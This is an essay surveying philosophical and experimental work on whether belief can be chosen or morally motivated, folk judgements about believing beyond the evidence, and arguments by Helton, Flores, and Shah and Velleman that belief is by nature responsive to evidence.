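Some philosophers think moral stakes can also raise the threshold of evidence needed for belief. Suppose a guest at a club sees a Black man near the door and infers that he is a waiter, because most of the Black men there are. If the man is a member, the mistake insults him. On this view, the guest needs better evidence than the statistics, even if they make the conclusion probable. In the work that Rinard cites, Tamar Gendler goes further and argues that opposing racism can sometimes require people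 to believe against the evidence.

Leary (2021), in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, distinguishes the debate about encroachment from the debate about pragmatism. An evidentialist can accept that higher stakes raise the threshold of evidence for justification and still hold that only evidence counts in favour of a belief. A pragmatist can reject encroachment, as Leary does, and say that the danger of the injection gives the nurse a practical reason not to make up her mind yet, without changing how much evidence she needs for her belief to be epistemically justified.

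An evidentialist who rejects encroachment could instead explain the case by saying that the nurse is justified in believing that the boy has no allergy but should check anyway, just as a skydiver checks a parachute that she believes is properly packed. The case alone doesn't decide between these explanations, since all of them imply that the nurse should look at the records.

The hospital parent's calm doesn't fit the usual examples of encroachment, which involve the harm of being wrong, because it is a benefit of having the belief. If such benefits could lower the threshold, an 80% chance of recovery might be enough for her to believe that her son will live, even though a stranger with the same information should remain undecided. Encroachment applies more naturally to Clifford's shipowner. His ship's many safe voyages might have been enough evidence for someone making a small bet that it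 would arrive, but he was about to send families to sea in it.

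## What ordinary people think others can and should believe

Philosophers on both sides of these disputes rely on what seems natural to say. Jonathan Bennett, who imagined Credam, thought that the idea of believing at will strikes most people who consider it as incoherent or absurd. When several research teams asked people, mostly in the United States, many said that a person can choose what to believe and that loyalty can affect what she ought to believe.

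### Choosing and refusing to believe

*Choosing and Refusing*, by Turri, Rose and Buckwalter, reports seven online experiments with US residents. In the first, 350 participants read about Mrs Platters, a governor's chief of staff. The governor says that anyone who stays in his administration must believe that a bill will pass. Mrs Platters wants to stay, so she tells herself that she chooses to believe it. In other versions she chooses to know it, want it or be in one of seven other states. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), agreement that she can choose to believe averaged 5.58, the highest of the ten states. In a second experiment, with 334 people, she chooses to believe that humans will soon discover intelligent aliens, because this belief makes people more satisfied with life. Agreement averaged 6.0.

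Participants were less sure that her choice had worked. When they rated the statement that she now believes the bill will pass because she chose to, their average did not differ significantly from the neutral answer of 4. For the aliens, the average was 4.97. Participants apparently found it easier to agree that people can choose their beliefs than that this woman had just done so.

In another experiment, 213 participants read about Malcolm, who has planned a party in the park and checks the forecast. Some read that he is very pessimistic and chooses to believe that it will rain, others that he is very optimistic and refuses to believe it. This difference affected participants' ratings far more than the forecast did. Agreement that he believes it will rain averaged 5.63 when he chose to believe it despite a 5% chance of rain, and 2.54 when he refused to believe it despite a 95% chance. However,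 a very pessimistic man might expect rain at a 5% chance without choosing to, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of Malcolm's choice from that of his temperament.

Participants were less convinced that someone who refuses to believe it is raining really lacks the belief when he can see the rain. In a version with 128 participants, Malcolm sees what look like raindrops hitting the window sill but refuses to believe that it is raining. Participants were neutral on average about whether he believes that it is raining (3.94). When he had only read that showers were likely, they mostly denied that he believes it (2.48).

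Turri and colleagues also checked whether participants were just repeating the character's own word. Eric hears a stirring speech and chooses "right now" to believe that "we can do the impossible". Participants could tick any of six words to describe his attitude, and 57 of 60 ticked "believes", while 22 ticked "accepts". When Eric instead chose to accept this, 41 of 61 still ticked "believes". This is some evidence that participants weren't just echoing him. But it may mean that the everyday word "believes" covers much of what philosophers call acceptance, and Williams never denied that people can accept things at will.

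Turri and colleagues argue that people are good at working out what others believe, and so would not attribute beliefs that are impossible by definition or that nobody can form. They conclude that voluntary belief is certainly conceivable and probably real. "Certainly conceivable" seems too strong, since a reader can enjoy a story in which a time traveller prevents his own birth without noticing that it makes no sense. Participants were also rather lenient. In one experiment's scenario, only 30% of legislators supported a bill, so it is hard to see how anyone could know that it would pass. Yet participants on average neither agreed nor disagreed that Mrs Platters could choose to know it.

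The answers aren't evidence against Hieronymi's view either. Someone who agrees that Eric immediately believed the slogan may think that he made himself believe it, which Hieronymi allows is possible. Turri and colleagues concede that belief might be involuntary by its nature even if the concept permits voluntary belief. They think this is unlikely, partly because research suggests that Tibetan monks can control their heart rates. But if the monks do this through training or meditation, their control is closer to the indirect control that nearly everyone accepts we have over belief.

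### Other people's beliefs and one's own

In seven studies reported in Cusimano and Goodwin's *People Judge Others to Have More Voluntary Control Over Beliefs* (2020), participants thought that other people were more able to change their beliefs voluntarily than they themselves were. The studies had more than 3,500 participants in total, according to PsyPost's *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs*. Participants thought this about both strangers and people close to them, whether the other person agreed or disagreed with them.

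The difference seems to come from what people consider when they answer. Those who thought about the strong evidence for their own beliefs reported that they couldn't believe otherwise. When they judged someone else, they more often relied on general ideas such as "Anyone can choose to believe anything."

People attribute more control over belief to others than to themselves, which makes it harder to argue from everyday judgement that the control is real. People's judgements about themselves seem better informed, since they can try to change a belief and notice that they fail, as Alston did. Cusimano told PsyPost that other psychological findings suggest these feelings of low control are closer to the truth, though he didn't think the question was settled. The feelings could still mislead people about their indirect control. A parent who has become optimistic by reading only success stories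 may feel that the evidence left her no choice.

### Reasoning as something people can start but not steer

In *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning*, Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues (2024) propose a more detailed account of how people understand mental control. People think that reasoning automatically produces whatever attitude is rational given the reasons a person has in mind, according to this account. They think she can decide whether to reason, and may be able to forget or suppress some of her reasons, but can't overrule the result.

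The researchers tested this in six experiments. The first two were about people who might forget or suppress what they knew, and the next two about people who could avoid scrutinising irrational attitudes they already had. The last two extended the account to intentions and choices, including choices under threat. They report that participants' judgements fitted the account in all six.

An earlier paper on part of this work, *Reason-Based Constraint in Theory of Mind* (2021), describes an experiment with 939 participants. In one story, a captain named Jeremiah hears a storm warning from a weather station that is either very reliable or very unreliable. Participants rated how easily he could make himself believe he would escape the storm, from 1 (extremely difficult) to 7 (extremely easy). They rated this for two methods: thinking about whether he would be caught, and taking a pill that made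 him forget how reliable the station was.

Ratings averaged 4.04 when his evidence for the storm was weak and 3.75 when it was strong. As Cusimano and colleagues had predicted, the effect of the evidence depended on the method. Similarly, when asked about desire, participants thought that Jeremiah could more easily come to want the storm by thinking about it if his ship was sound (4.24) than if it was in poor repair (3.86). With the pill, the order reversed, because forgetting that a ship is in poor repair makes a storm seem less frightening, while forgetting that it is sound makes it seem more frightening.

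These differences are small, and 3.75 is only just on the difficult side of neutral. Participants seem to have thought that strong evidence makes a contrary belief somewhat harder to form, but not impossible.

The results still help to explain the answers about Malcolm. Participants read only that he chose, so they could imagine him using any method. When the researchers named a method, participants gave more weight to the evidence. They then described something close to Kunda's view that people reach the conclusions they want by controlling which evidence they consider.

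### Prescribing optimism

Earlier researchers had found that people sometimes recommend overconfidence. The review *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2021) describes participants who thought that someone deciding whether to open a small business should be realistic about its chances, but that someone who had already opened one should be overconfident. But participants may have assumed that someone who had opened a business had better evidence that it would succeed.

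Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, therefore asked participants what they thought the evidence supported. In their first study, 839 American adults each read one of six stories in which the evidence favours one belief and a moral consideration favours another. In one, Adam hears that the police have found cocaine in the room of his childhood friend John, who has no roommate and has been seen with drug dealers. John says he is innocent and asks Adam to trust him. In another, Brian, who has just married at 19, reads that 70% of similar couples divorce within five years.

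Participants first estimated what a perfectly detached AI would conclude from everything in the character's mind. They then gave the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates that the evidence allowed, and finally said what the character ought to believe. The slider for this last answer started at the estimate they considered most accurate, so anyone who thought belief should follow the evidence could leave it there.

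The table gives average probabilities for the morally preferable conclusion, such as that John is innocent or that Brian will stay married. The last two columns give the percentage of participants who said the character ought to be more optimistic than the most accurate estimate and the percentage who recommended a belief outside the range they had said the evidence allowed.

| Story | Most accurate | Ought to believe | Recommended extra optimism | Went beyond the evidence |
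|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil who misbehaved will behave tomorrow | 17% | 25% | 52% | 13% |
| A husband will survive a rare cancer | 24% | 36% | 54% | 23% |
| A friend is innocent | 39% | 44% | 56% | 9% |
| A marriage will last | 49% | 68% | 66% | 33% |
| A Black man in a dangerous area is no threat | 30% | 39% | 56% | 14% |
| A woman at a medical practice is the surgeon | 30% | 31% | 34% | 8% |
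| All stories | 31% | 41% | 53% | 17% |

About half of the participants recommended a belief more optimistic than their own best reading of the evidence, but only about one in six recommended one they thought the evidence ruled out. Some of this extra optimism is probably noise. In the story about the surgeon, 34% recommended extra optimism although the average barely moved, so others must have recommended extra pessimism. In the other five stories, the average rose significantly. Participants who agreed more strongly with the relevant moral principle, such as that it is good to give friends the benefit of the doubt, tended to recommend more optimism.

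The marriage and cancer stories produced the most recommendations that went beyond the evidence, but they are the hardest to interpret. Brian's confidence might help his marriage last, and some participants may have counted that as evidence. Adam's story avoids this problem because his beliefs can't change whose cocaine it was. Participants still thought he should be more optimistic than the evidence warranted, but by only 5 percentage points on average, and few went outside the range they had set.

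### Needing less evidence, or having another justification

Cusimano and Lombrozo distinguish two ways Adam's friendship could make it all right for him to believe John. It could lower the amount of evidence he needs, or justify the belief even without enough evidence.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the evidence makes it 0.6 probable that John is innocent, and a neutral acquaintance may believe this only if it is at least 0.8 probable. The acquaintance should not believe it, but if friendship lowers Adam's threshold to 0.55, Adam may, because he has sufficient evidence by the standard that applies to him. If the evidence instead makes John's innocence only 0.4 probable, Adam falls short even of the lower threshold. He may then believe John is innocent only if loyalty is a justification in its own right and outweighs the lack of evidence. Lowering the threshold resembles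 moral encroachment, while counting loyalty as a separate justification resembles pragmatism.

The 17% who went beyond the evidence in the first study seem to have had the second route in mind. To test for the first route, Cusimano and Lombrozo compared the most optimistic estimates that participants thought the evidence allowed the character and the AI. These averaged 54% for the character and 50% for the AI. The most pessimistic estimates averaged 19% for both, so participants weren't simply allowing a human more uncertainty. But this measures a threshold only indirectly, because it concerns which probabilities fit the evidence, not how high a probability must be before someone may believe.

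In the second study, 1,021 participants answered direct questions about sufficient evidence. Each read one of four stories in which two people share all their information and reach the same conclusion. In one story, Adam tells everything he knows to Jasmine, who has lost touch with John. In one version, both decide that John is innocent, Adam out of loyalty and Jasmine because she hates to think of anyone getting involved in drugs. In the other, they set these motives aside and decide that he is guilty. Participants rated each belief from 1 to 7, and the table gives averages across all four stories.

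| Belief and believer | Sufficient evidence | Justified and permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, moral reason | 3.87 | 5.02 |
| Optimistic, mere preference | 3.37 | 4.34 |
| Evidence-based, despite a moral reason | 4.36 | 5.04 |
| Evidence-based, despite a preference | 4.52 | 5.30 |

Participants gave people with a moral reason to be optimistic more credit for optimism and slightly less for following the evidence. As the second route implies, the moral quality of a belief also predicted how justified participants thought it was when the researchers controlled for the evidence. This last result is only a correlation, and participants who liked a belief may have rated it highly on everything.

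Some participants might have doubted that the two characters had the same information. For the third study, Cusimano and Lombrozo recruited 233 people to read about Brian and his friend Patrick and estimate what each man's evidence supported. They analysed only the 142 people whose two estimates were within 10 points of each other. These participants put the chance of divorce at nearly 60%. Yet those who read that Brian believed there was no chance of divorce rated his belief as more justified (5.24) than did those who read that he believed there was a 70% chance (4.05). They also rated his evidence as more sufficient (4.40 against 3.33).

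If divorce is more likely than not, Brian can hardly have better evidence that it won't happen than that it probably will. But different participants rated the two beliefs, so nobody had to compare them. Some may also have read "no chance" as expressing Brian's resolve. A related worry is that Brian's belief is evidence because it is self-fulfilling. Cusimano and Lombrozo reply that his pessimism should then also have seemed better supported than Patrick's, but participants thought it was less well supported.

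Participants rated Brian as having slightly more control over his belief than Patrick (4.47 against 3.96), so they weren't excusing him as unable to help being biased. They also gave him a much stronger moral obligation to be optimistic (4.32 against 2.15). Those who saw a larger difference in obligation also tended to think that pessimism would spoil Brian's behaviour more than Patrick's. Such an effect on behaviour is the kind of practical reason for belief that pragmatists have in mind.

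### Valuing evidence and making exceptions

In a survey that Cusimano and Lombrozo cite, Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka found that 78% of participants agreed with statements such as that being able to justify their beliefs with rational arguments and evidence is important to them. This is compatible with the results about Adam and Brian, because someone can value evidence in general and still make exceptions for friends and spouses. Someone who thinks that friends need less evidence may not even regard this as an exception. Evidence also mattered a great deal in the experiments. On average, participants said the characters ought to put the chance of the happier outcome at only 41%, and they rated evidence-based beliefs as more justified overall.

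In PsyPost's *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial*, Cusimano said that people might also hold others to a different standard from themselves, and that the studies show only what people think is right, not how they reason. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) later examined people's views of their own beliefs. It found that people often notice and approve of their own biases when the motive is moral, although psychologists had generally assumed that people don't notice their biases. If so, such a person comes closer to meeting Leary's condition for believing for a practical reason than the participants who expected to earn €15 by being confident, since she may think of loyalty as her reason.

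An evidentialist can accept most of this. When participants say that Brian ought to be optimistic, they may mean only that he ought to try to be. They may also think that Brian's belief would be incorrect if he later divorced, which is all that Shah's norm requires. Their ratings of "sufficient evidence" are harder to explain this way, but an evidentialist can say that these ratings are mistaken, since people often overrate the evidence for a conclusion they want. The studies do count against the claim that evidentialism is common sense.

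Common sense may also differ from place to place. Nearly all these participants lived in the United States and were recruited through websites that pay people for short tasks. In the experiments on choosing to believe, between 91% and 97% were native English speakers. Cusimano and Lombrozo mention earlier research in which Christians were more likely than Jews to regard disrespectful attitudes as morally wrong and under a person's control. The stories in Cusimano and Lombrozo's own experiments are mostly about people with a duty to think well of someone close to them, and they expect different answers when other duties compete with that one. If the police suspected John of sexual assault instead of possessing cocaine, participants might say that Adam owed it to the possible victim to be impartial.

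## The argument that belief is by nature responsive to evidence

Readers of Brian's story thought he was more likely than not to divorce, yet they seem to have readily accepted that he believed there was no chance of it. On the strict reading of the constitutive claim, he can't believe this unless he has misjudged his evidence. Many philosophers treat some version of the claim as obvious, and Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, complains that they rarely argue for it.

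### Four versions of the claim

The table lists four versions, roughly from strongest to weakest, and applies each to the parent who hears from the surgeon that her son's chances are now about even.

| Version | What it implies about the parent | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit: beliefs always fit the evidence as the believer sees it | If she has taken in the news, she no longer believes that her son will recover | One person who sees that the evidence is against her belief and keeps it |
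| Tendency: beliefs tend to change with the evidence | Her confidence will probably fall, though fear may prop it up | Beliefs that ordinarily stay the same whatever evidence the believer meets |
| Capacity: believers are able to change their beliefs rationally in response to evidence | She is able to lose confidence because of the news, even if fear stops her | A belief that the believer could not change rationally even in good conditions |
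| Norm: evidential standards apply to beliefs | Her confidence is open to criticism, whether or not she can change it | A belief that nobody could fault for going against the evidence |

The fit claim is the strict reading, and the capacity claim is the weaker one, which Flores defends. Experiments on motivated reasoning don't quite refute the fit claim, because people who reach the conclusion they want usually find some evidence for it first. Rinard's example of a man with a phobia of flying is a better counterexample, if he really believes he will die on the plane even though he knows that flying is safe.

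Stubborn people are a problem for the tendency claim. Suppose no scandal has ever lowered a woman's opinion of her political party. Her belief in the party doesn't tend to change with the evidence, but she may still be able to change it. The norm claim isn't about psychology, so no experiment on how beliefs change could refute it. It therefore looks like the safest of the four, but Helton tries to derive the capacity claim from it.

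### Belief, assumption and imagination

Someone who believes that a train is coming regards this as true, but so does someone who assumes it for the sake of argument or imagines it. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) ask what distinguishes belief from these other attitudes.

The obvious answer is that people act on their beliefs, but Velleman had already argued that they also act on what they imagine. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a course handout on that earlier work, describes a child who is pretending to be an elephant. She wants a drink, so she stretches out her arm (her trunk) towards a chair (a pail of water). Velleman doubts that she just believes elephants drink this way and wants to behave like one. He thinks this explanation makes her sound like an adult giving a performance, and that it can't explain how children invent new moves in such games.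 He also uses Hume's example of a man hanging high above the ground in a metal cage. The man knows that the cage is secure, but he imagines falling and clings to the bars.

Shah and Velleman conclude that the difference lies in how people form, keep and give up these attitudes. A person makes an assumption because it is useful in an argument or an inquiry, and she drops it when it stops being useful. Whether it is true doesn't matter. Beliefs form and disappear in response to evidence and reasoning. The argument for the constitutive claim is then:

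1. Believing, assuming and imagining something all involve regarding it as true.
2. All of them can lead a person to act as if it were true.
3. So the effect of belief on action doesn't distinguish it from the others.
4. Beliefs respond to evidence, while assumptions and imaginings need not.
5. So responding to evidence is part of what makes an attitude a belief.

The handout attributes to Rosen an objection to the second premise. Adults who imagine a bear on the seminar table do not run away. Velleman answers that they also believe there is no bear, and that this belief holds them back. However, if beliefs and imaginings affect action in the same way, it is unclear why the belief should override the imagining. *Doxastic Normativity* raises a related objection. It makes sense for someone who wants to catch a train to intend to run if she believes that running is the only way to catch it,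 but not if she only imagines that it is.

This seems right, and it means belief may have a distinctive role in action after all. But belief could differ from imagination in both respects, so the objection weakens the argument without showing that its conclusion is false.

The last step is also weaker than it looks. Flying is a good way to tell birds from most other animals, but ostriches are birds. Likewise, the contrast with imagination shows at most that beliefs generally respond to evidence. A few might not respond at all and still be beliefs because they resemble the rest in other ways.

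Shah and Velleman need only a modest kind of responsiveness. They point out that if belief could respond only to evidence, wishful thinking could never influence it. Velleman also allowed for mechanisms that make certain beliefs false, such as a disposition to overestimate one's own popularity, as long as those beliefs still respond somewhat to signs of the truth. The same answer may work for beliefs picked up from fiction, which Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti, in *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief*, present as a problem for the view that belief aims at truth. A reader who has absorbed a false date from a novel will normally give it up when she checks an encyclopedia.

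### From what people ought to revise to what they can revise

Helton defends a version of the capacity claim. On her view, a state is a belief only if the person who has it can rationally revise it in response to any strong evidence against it that is available to her. She can do this if, given how her mind works, there are possible situations in which she does.

Evidence can change a belief without the person revising it rationally. Suppose a man who believes that extraterrestrials don't exist reads in a reliable newspaper that the government has captured one. The shock makes him fall off his chair, and the blow to his head wipes out that belief.

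In outline, Helton argues:

1. If a person has strong enough evidence against one of her beliefs, she ought to revise it.
2. If she ought to revise it, she is able to revise it.
3. So if a person has strong enough evidence against one of her beliefs, she is able to revise it.

The "ought" here is a rational obligation, which other obligations can outweigh. Someone who promised to attend a friend's viola concert but stopped on the way to help an injured child still had an obligation to attend. Helton allows that a parent might have a moral duty to believe her child's denial of shoplifting even after seeing the surveillance footage, though rationality would still count against the belief. Pragmatists who think there are both practical and evidential reasons for belief can therefore accept the first premise, but Rinard, who denies that evidence is in itself a reason, probably can't.

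Helton supports this premise by comparing belief with idle thought. Someone bored by a philosophy talk may entertain the thought that she rules Sweden. She has excellent evidence that she doesn't, but the thought isn't irrational. Helton thinks that if beliefs could be equally exempt from criticism, it would hardly matter whether a state was a belief.

For the second premise, Helton points out that people who read English but not Mandarin aren't irrational if they miss a glaring contradiction between a Mandarin text and its English translation, while someone fluent in both languages might be. She thinks the best explanation is that rationality can't require people to do what their minds are incapable of.

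Sharon Ryan offers an apparent counterexample to this. The police have conclusive evidence that your friend, a kleptomaniac called Sticky Fingers, stole your most prized possession. You can't bring yourself to stop believing that she is innocent, but you ought to. Helton replies that her premise doesn't require voluntary control, which is all you lack. You might still change your mind after years of thinking about the evidence, or if you stopped being fond of your friend. If nothing could ever change your mind, she says, it might be better if you gave up the belief, but rationality couldn't require it, just as nobody has a duty to leap across a mile-wide chasm to save a child.

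This is the hardest part of the argument to accept, because many people would consider a conviction that nothing could change extremely irrational.

Helton imagines a woman who has good evidence that the farmers' market is on Fridays, and then suffers a small brain lesion that leaves her unable to revise this one view. The woman reads flyers and hears from friends that the market has moved to Sundays, but she still turns up every Friday with her bags and tells anyone who asks that the market is that day. Helton's view has the surprising consequence, which she accepts, that the woman doesn't believe the market is on Fridays.

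Michael Bishop asks about a woman with the same lesion who, by luck, never comes across any evidence that the market has moved. She never fails to respond to contrary evidence, so Helton's original account allowed that she might have a belief. It would be odd if one woman had a belief and the other did not only because someone had handed out flyers. Helton agrees and changes her account so that it depends on how a state would respond if there were evidence against it.

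Neil Van Leeuwen has a more basic objection. Suppose Pam and Fritz think that their dog, Ireland, ought to come when they call her. It would be silly to infer that she can come, because she might be deaf. Helton replies that she doesn't rely on the norm alone. She would give up her view if few human mental states were revisable, but there is evidence that many stubborn ones are. She cites a 2012 study by Schwind and colleagues, in which participants said how they felt about using medicine to improve mental or athletic performance and then chose one of eight arguments to read. They tended to choose an argument for their own side, and their views hardly changed. When the researchers encouraged participants to read an argument for the other side, their views became more moderate.

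The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend much less on the norm and more on the evidence. It also means the argument can't show that a particular stubborn person can change her mind, only that if she can't, her conviction is not a belief.

### What the concept of belief is for

Flores argues for the capacity claim by considering what the concept of belief is for, a method that Edward Craig and Michael Hannon applied to knowledge. They suggested that people need a concept of knowledge to pick out good informants, then asked when people would apply a concept with that purpose. Flores's argument has five main steps.

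1. People need to know when they could change someone's mind by offering evidence. Flores borrows the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's phrase "space of reasons" for exchanges in which people offer evidence and treat rationality as the standard for responding to it. Bullying someone or playing on her emotions falls outside it. The proposal is that one central purpose of the concept of belief is to mark the attitudes that people can discuss in this way.

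2. Suppose a nurse is wondering whether to show the parent some new figures. It makes sense to do so if the parent is there, if the two of them can communicate, and if the parent is likely to respond in what the nurse considers a rational way in the few minutes they have. The nurse also has to be able to tell that she is likely to.

3. Other people need the concept too, and they have different amounts of time and different ideas of what is rational. So it can't depend on whether the parent is in the room or on what this nurse can tell. What matters to everyone is whether the parent would respond to evidence in ways that really are rational.

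4. It would be too demanding to require that anyone could change her mind at any time, since many ordinary beliefs are hard to change. It would be too lenient to require only that evidence might change her mind in some freak situation, because that would give other people no assurance that talking to her was worthwhile. Flores therefore settles on a capacity, which is a feature of the attitude that produces rational responses when nothing interferes.

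5. So, necessarily, anyone who believes something has the capacity to respond to evidence bearing on it by rationally updating that belief.

Flores then checks this condition against the way people attribute beliefs. The condition doesn't exclude animals, because responding to evidence requires neither language nor reflection. Bees appear to update their mental maps when another bee dances to show them where to find pollen. Caterpillars, by contrast, find food by climbing towards the light. If someone puts a lamp at the bottom of the tree, they climb down and starve, so they don't seem to have a belief about which way is up.

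The first step is the most open to dispute. An obvious alternative is that people attribute beliefs to predict one another's behaviour. Flores grants that this is one purpose of the concept, but replies that it doesn't single out belief, since desires also help to predict behaviour. A defender of the alternative could reply that to predict what a person will do, we need to know what she takes the world to be like as well as what she wants. So the concept probably has both purposes. They don't conflict in most cases, but they do in the case of the woman with the lesion. Calling her conviction a belief helps her friends to predict where she will be on Friday, but misleads them about whether to show her a flyer. Flores needs to explain why guiding that decision matters more than predicting her behaviour.

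### Masks and the tropical holiday

A glass in thick padding won't break when someone drops it, but it is still fragile. Philosophers call the padding a mask because it hides the fragility without removing it. According to Flores, distraction, social pressure and the desire to keep a belief can similarly mask a person's capacity to respond to evidence.

Flores assumes that someone with this capacity will rationally update her belief whenever she receives relevant evidence in suitable conditions and nothing masks the capacity. On this assumption, an attitude is not a belief if there is any possible situation in which the person who holds it receives such evidence, in suitable conditions and without masks, and does not rationally update it.

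Suppose a teacher is grading papers in her apartment while imagining that she is on a tropical holiday. She can see the papers and the apartment, and she believes that she is at home grading, which shows that her capacity to respond to evidence is working. Yet she goes on imagining the holiday despite this evidence, so her imagining is not a belief.

The handout on Velleman describes a harder case, also Rosen's. A history teacher tells a student to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible, and the student corrects the scene as he learns more. His imagining follows the evidence, but it isn't a belief. Flores argues that even people who decide to adjust their imaginings to the evidence wouldn't bother to in some possible situations. For example, the student could stop correcting the scene once his homework was done, but he doesn't need to decide to let evidence affect his beliefs.

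Flores's test is stricter than Helton's original definition. Helton requires only that a person would revise the state in some situations compatible with the way their mind works, while a single failure to revise in good conditions is enough to fail Flores's test. The test can also only rule attitudes out, because however often someone has changed their mind, there might be a situation in which they would fail to.

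### How well the arguments hold up

Flores rejects the first premise of Helton's argument, that every believer with strong contrary evidence ought to revise her belief. On Flores's view, bees have beliefs, but it makes no sense to blame a bee for being irrational, and "ought" plausibly applies only to those whom it makes sense to praise or blame. But we can assess how well any belief responds to evidence.

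Helton's best reply is probably that her "ought" doesn't involve blame. A bee that has the information and is able to use it makes a mistake if it flies the wrong way. But the weaker the "ought" becomes, the less clearly it implies an ability. A stopped clock is defective because it shows the wrong time, although it can't show the right one. Helton could instead restrict her argument to people who are responsible for their beliefs. It would then support the capacity claim for most adults, but it would no longer show what belief is by nature.

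Flores also reports that Eric Schwitzgebel and Aaron Zimmerman would reform the concept of belief so that it included states that no evidence could change. The woman with the lesion makes this proposal attractive, since she sincerely says that the market is on Fridays, plans her week around it and draws conclusions from it. Helton answers that none of these features is enough for belief, since people also act on pretences and reason from suppositions. But the woman does all three at once, and she isn't pretending.

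Bishop makes a similar point by imagining that he and his cleverer sister both accept and bet on a proposition so complicated that she could revise it but he never could. Helton's view implies that only the sister believes the proposition, and Helton accepts this. Helton infers that beliefs guide action because they are ways of regarding something as true, and that their being beliefs adds nothing to the explanation. Bishop suggests, not very seriously, that this might be a good argument that there are no beliefs.

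Flores's best reply to the reformers is that a concept of belief restricted to responsive states is more useful. It explains why we hold beliefs to standards of evidence, and it directs attention to the masks when someone is being irrational, so that we don't write her off as unable to reason. These advantages are real, but they are only reasons to classify mental states this way. Someone who used "belief" more broadly and distinguished responsive beliefs from fixed ones could have most of the same benefits. Flores is open to the weaker conclusion that responsiveness is typical of belief but not strictly necessary, and the arguments support that conclusion better.

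The other worry is that masks make the capacity claim impossible to refute. Whenever someone ignores good evidence, the claim's defenders can say that something must be masking her capacity, and Helton admits that her list of masks is incomplete. Defenders can reply that we can identify a mask independently and sometimes remove it. In the study by Schwind and colleagues, for example, participants' views shifted once they read what they would otherwise have avoided. To test the claim on the hospital parent, someone would have to say beforehand what was masking her capacity. If it was fear, she should become less confident when she is calmer and goes over the surgeon's news again. If she didn't, and defenders offered each new explanation only after the previous one had failed, it would be reasonable to stop believing in the capacity.

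It isn't always clear whether something masks a capacity or removes it. Helton treats the lesion as removing it, but says that a parent's feelings could do either when she is emotionally convinced that her child is innocent of shoplifting. Her conviction is a belief if she would change her mind once the feelings faded, but it may not be one if it couldn't exist without them.

Another question is how much effort counts. Bishop describes a sportswriter who accepts a false mathematical claim that he doesn't care about. Working out that it is false might take him 20 seconds, three hours or the rest of his life. Wherever Helton draws the line, the sportswriter could believe the claim at 33 and no longer believe it at 34, just because he had run out of time to disprove it. Helton replies that there may be no fact of the matter in some cases. A commenter on her paper asked whether her view is too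 weak to be interesting if it allows for years of exposure to evidence, and she answered that it still excludes at least some suppositions, moods and perceptual experiences.

### Room for practical motives

The capacity claim concerns what a believer is able to do, and leaves open how she formed her belief and what sustains it. On Helton's view, a belief need not have been formed in response to evidence. So even if the parent's need for calm sustains her confidence after she hears that the chances are about even, she still believes that her son will recover, provided that she has the capacity to respond to the news and her need is only masking that capacity.

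The capacity claim doesn't settle whether that need is also her reason for the belief. McCormick would allow that it is, while Kelly would say that it can only affect how she sees the evidence.

Flores's own account of how beliefs change is closer to Kelly's. It holds that evidence changes beliefs directly, while motives and emotions work indirectly by shaping the evidence a person takes in. This resembles Kunda's view of motivated reasoning. If McCormick's friend Susan really believed that something of her would survive simply because the belief was comforting, cases like hers would be hard to explain on this account. But the account is a further hypothesis about psychology, and the argument from the purpose of the concept doesn't depend on it.

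The capacity claim does exclude some states that a person might want for practical reasons. Suppose John Doe is more likely to recover if he believes he will. He takes a pill that makes him certain he will recover and permanently unable to respond to evidence that he won't. On Flores's view, the pill hasn't given him a belief, although the certainty might help him just as much as a belief would.

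### Why a norm does not simply follow

The claim that belief by nature responds to evidence may seem to imply that people ought to believe what their evidence supports. Constitutivism about epistemic norms is the view that the nature of belief explains why they have reason to do so. Cowie and Greenberg (2018), in *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity*, describe it as an attractive middle way between treating these reasons as a brute fact and basing them on the benefits of following the evidence. The second option faces the problem that following the evidence sometimes has no benefit.

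Much of the argument depends on what it means for belief to aim at truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, the phrase is supposed to capture a special relation between belief and truth. There is something wrong with believing that snow is black, but not with imagining it. The aim might be an intention, a function or a norm. It can't be an intention that every believer has, because, as Shah and Velleman note, many beliefs come from processes such as perception, which don't involve the believer's goals.

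Flores thinks that belief has a function, and that a belief succeeds when it responds rationally to evidence. But this is success only in the sense in which a murderer succeeds by murdering, which doesn't mean that anyone ought to murder. Velleman once thought that the standard of correctness for belief followed from belief's aim. He gave up this view after Shah objected that how an attitude is regulated need not determine how it ought to turn out.

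Shah and Velleman therefore make the standard a separate part of the concept of belief, and use it to explain transparency, as Shah did on his own. Cowie and Greenberg reply that this explanation works only if people always follow the standards they accept, and that people often don't, as when they think they ought to give money to charity but give none. A defender could say that rational people follow the standards they accept. The standard would then explain only why rational deliberation about belief is confined to the question of truth. But we could explain that just as well by supposing that rational beliefs respond only to evidence.

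Shah and Velleman offer a more limited principle, that nobody can apply the standard of truth to an attitude while trying only to make it meet some unrelated standard. Cowie and Greenberg answer that this principle still allows people to be moved partly by considerations other than truth. A parent who considered both the truth and her need for calm would not violate it, but her deliberation wouldn't be transparent.

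Cowie and Greenberg make a similar argument about the sentence "Climate change is happening, but I don't believe it is." It could be true, but it would be absurd to think it. If the absurdity came from a norm of truth, it should be just as absurd to think "It is correct to believe that climate change is happening, but I don't." They compare the second thought with "I ought to give money to charity, but I don't", which may be an honest admission.

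Even if the concept of belief includes a standard of correctness, we can ask why anyone should care about meeting it. The rules of chess settle which moves are legal, but a father who lets his small daughter take back a move may have no reason to enforce them. Constitutivists can reply that people can't give up having beliefs the way they can give up chess. This doesn't seem to help, since a compulsive liar doesn't have a reason to lie well just because he can't stop. Horst's *In Defense of Constitutivism About Epistemic Normativity* disputes an assumption behind the objection that constitutive standards never generate reasons, and argues that the standard for belief can explain reasons for belief.

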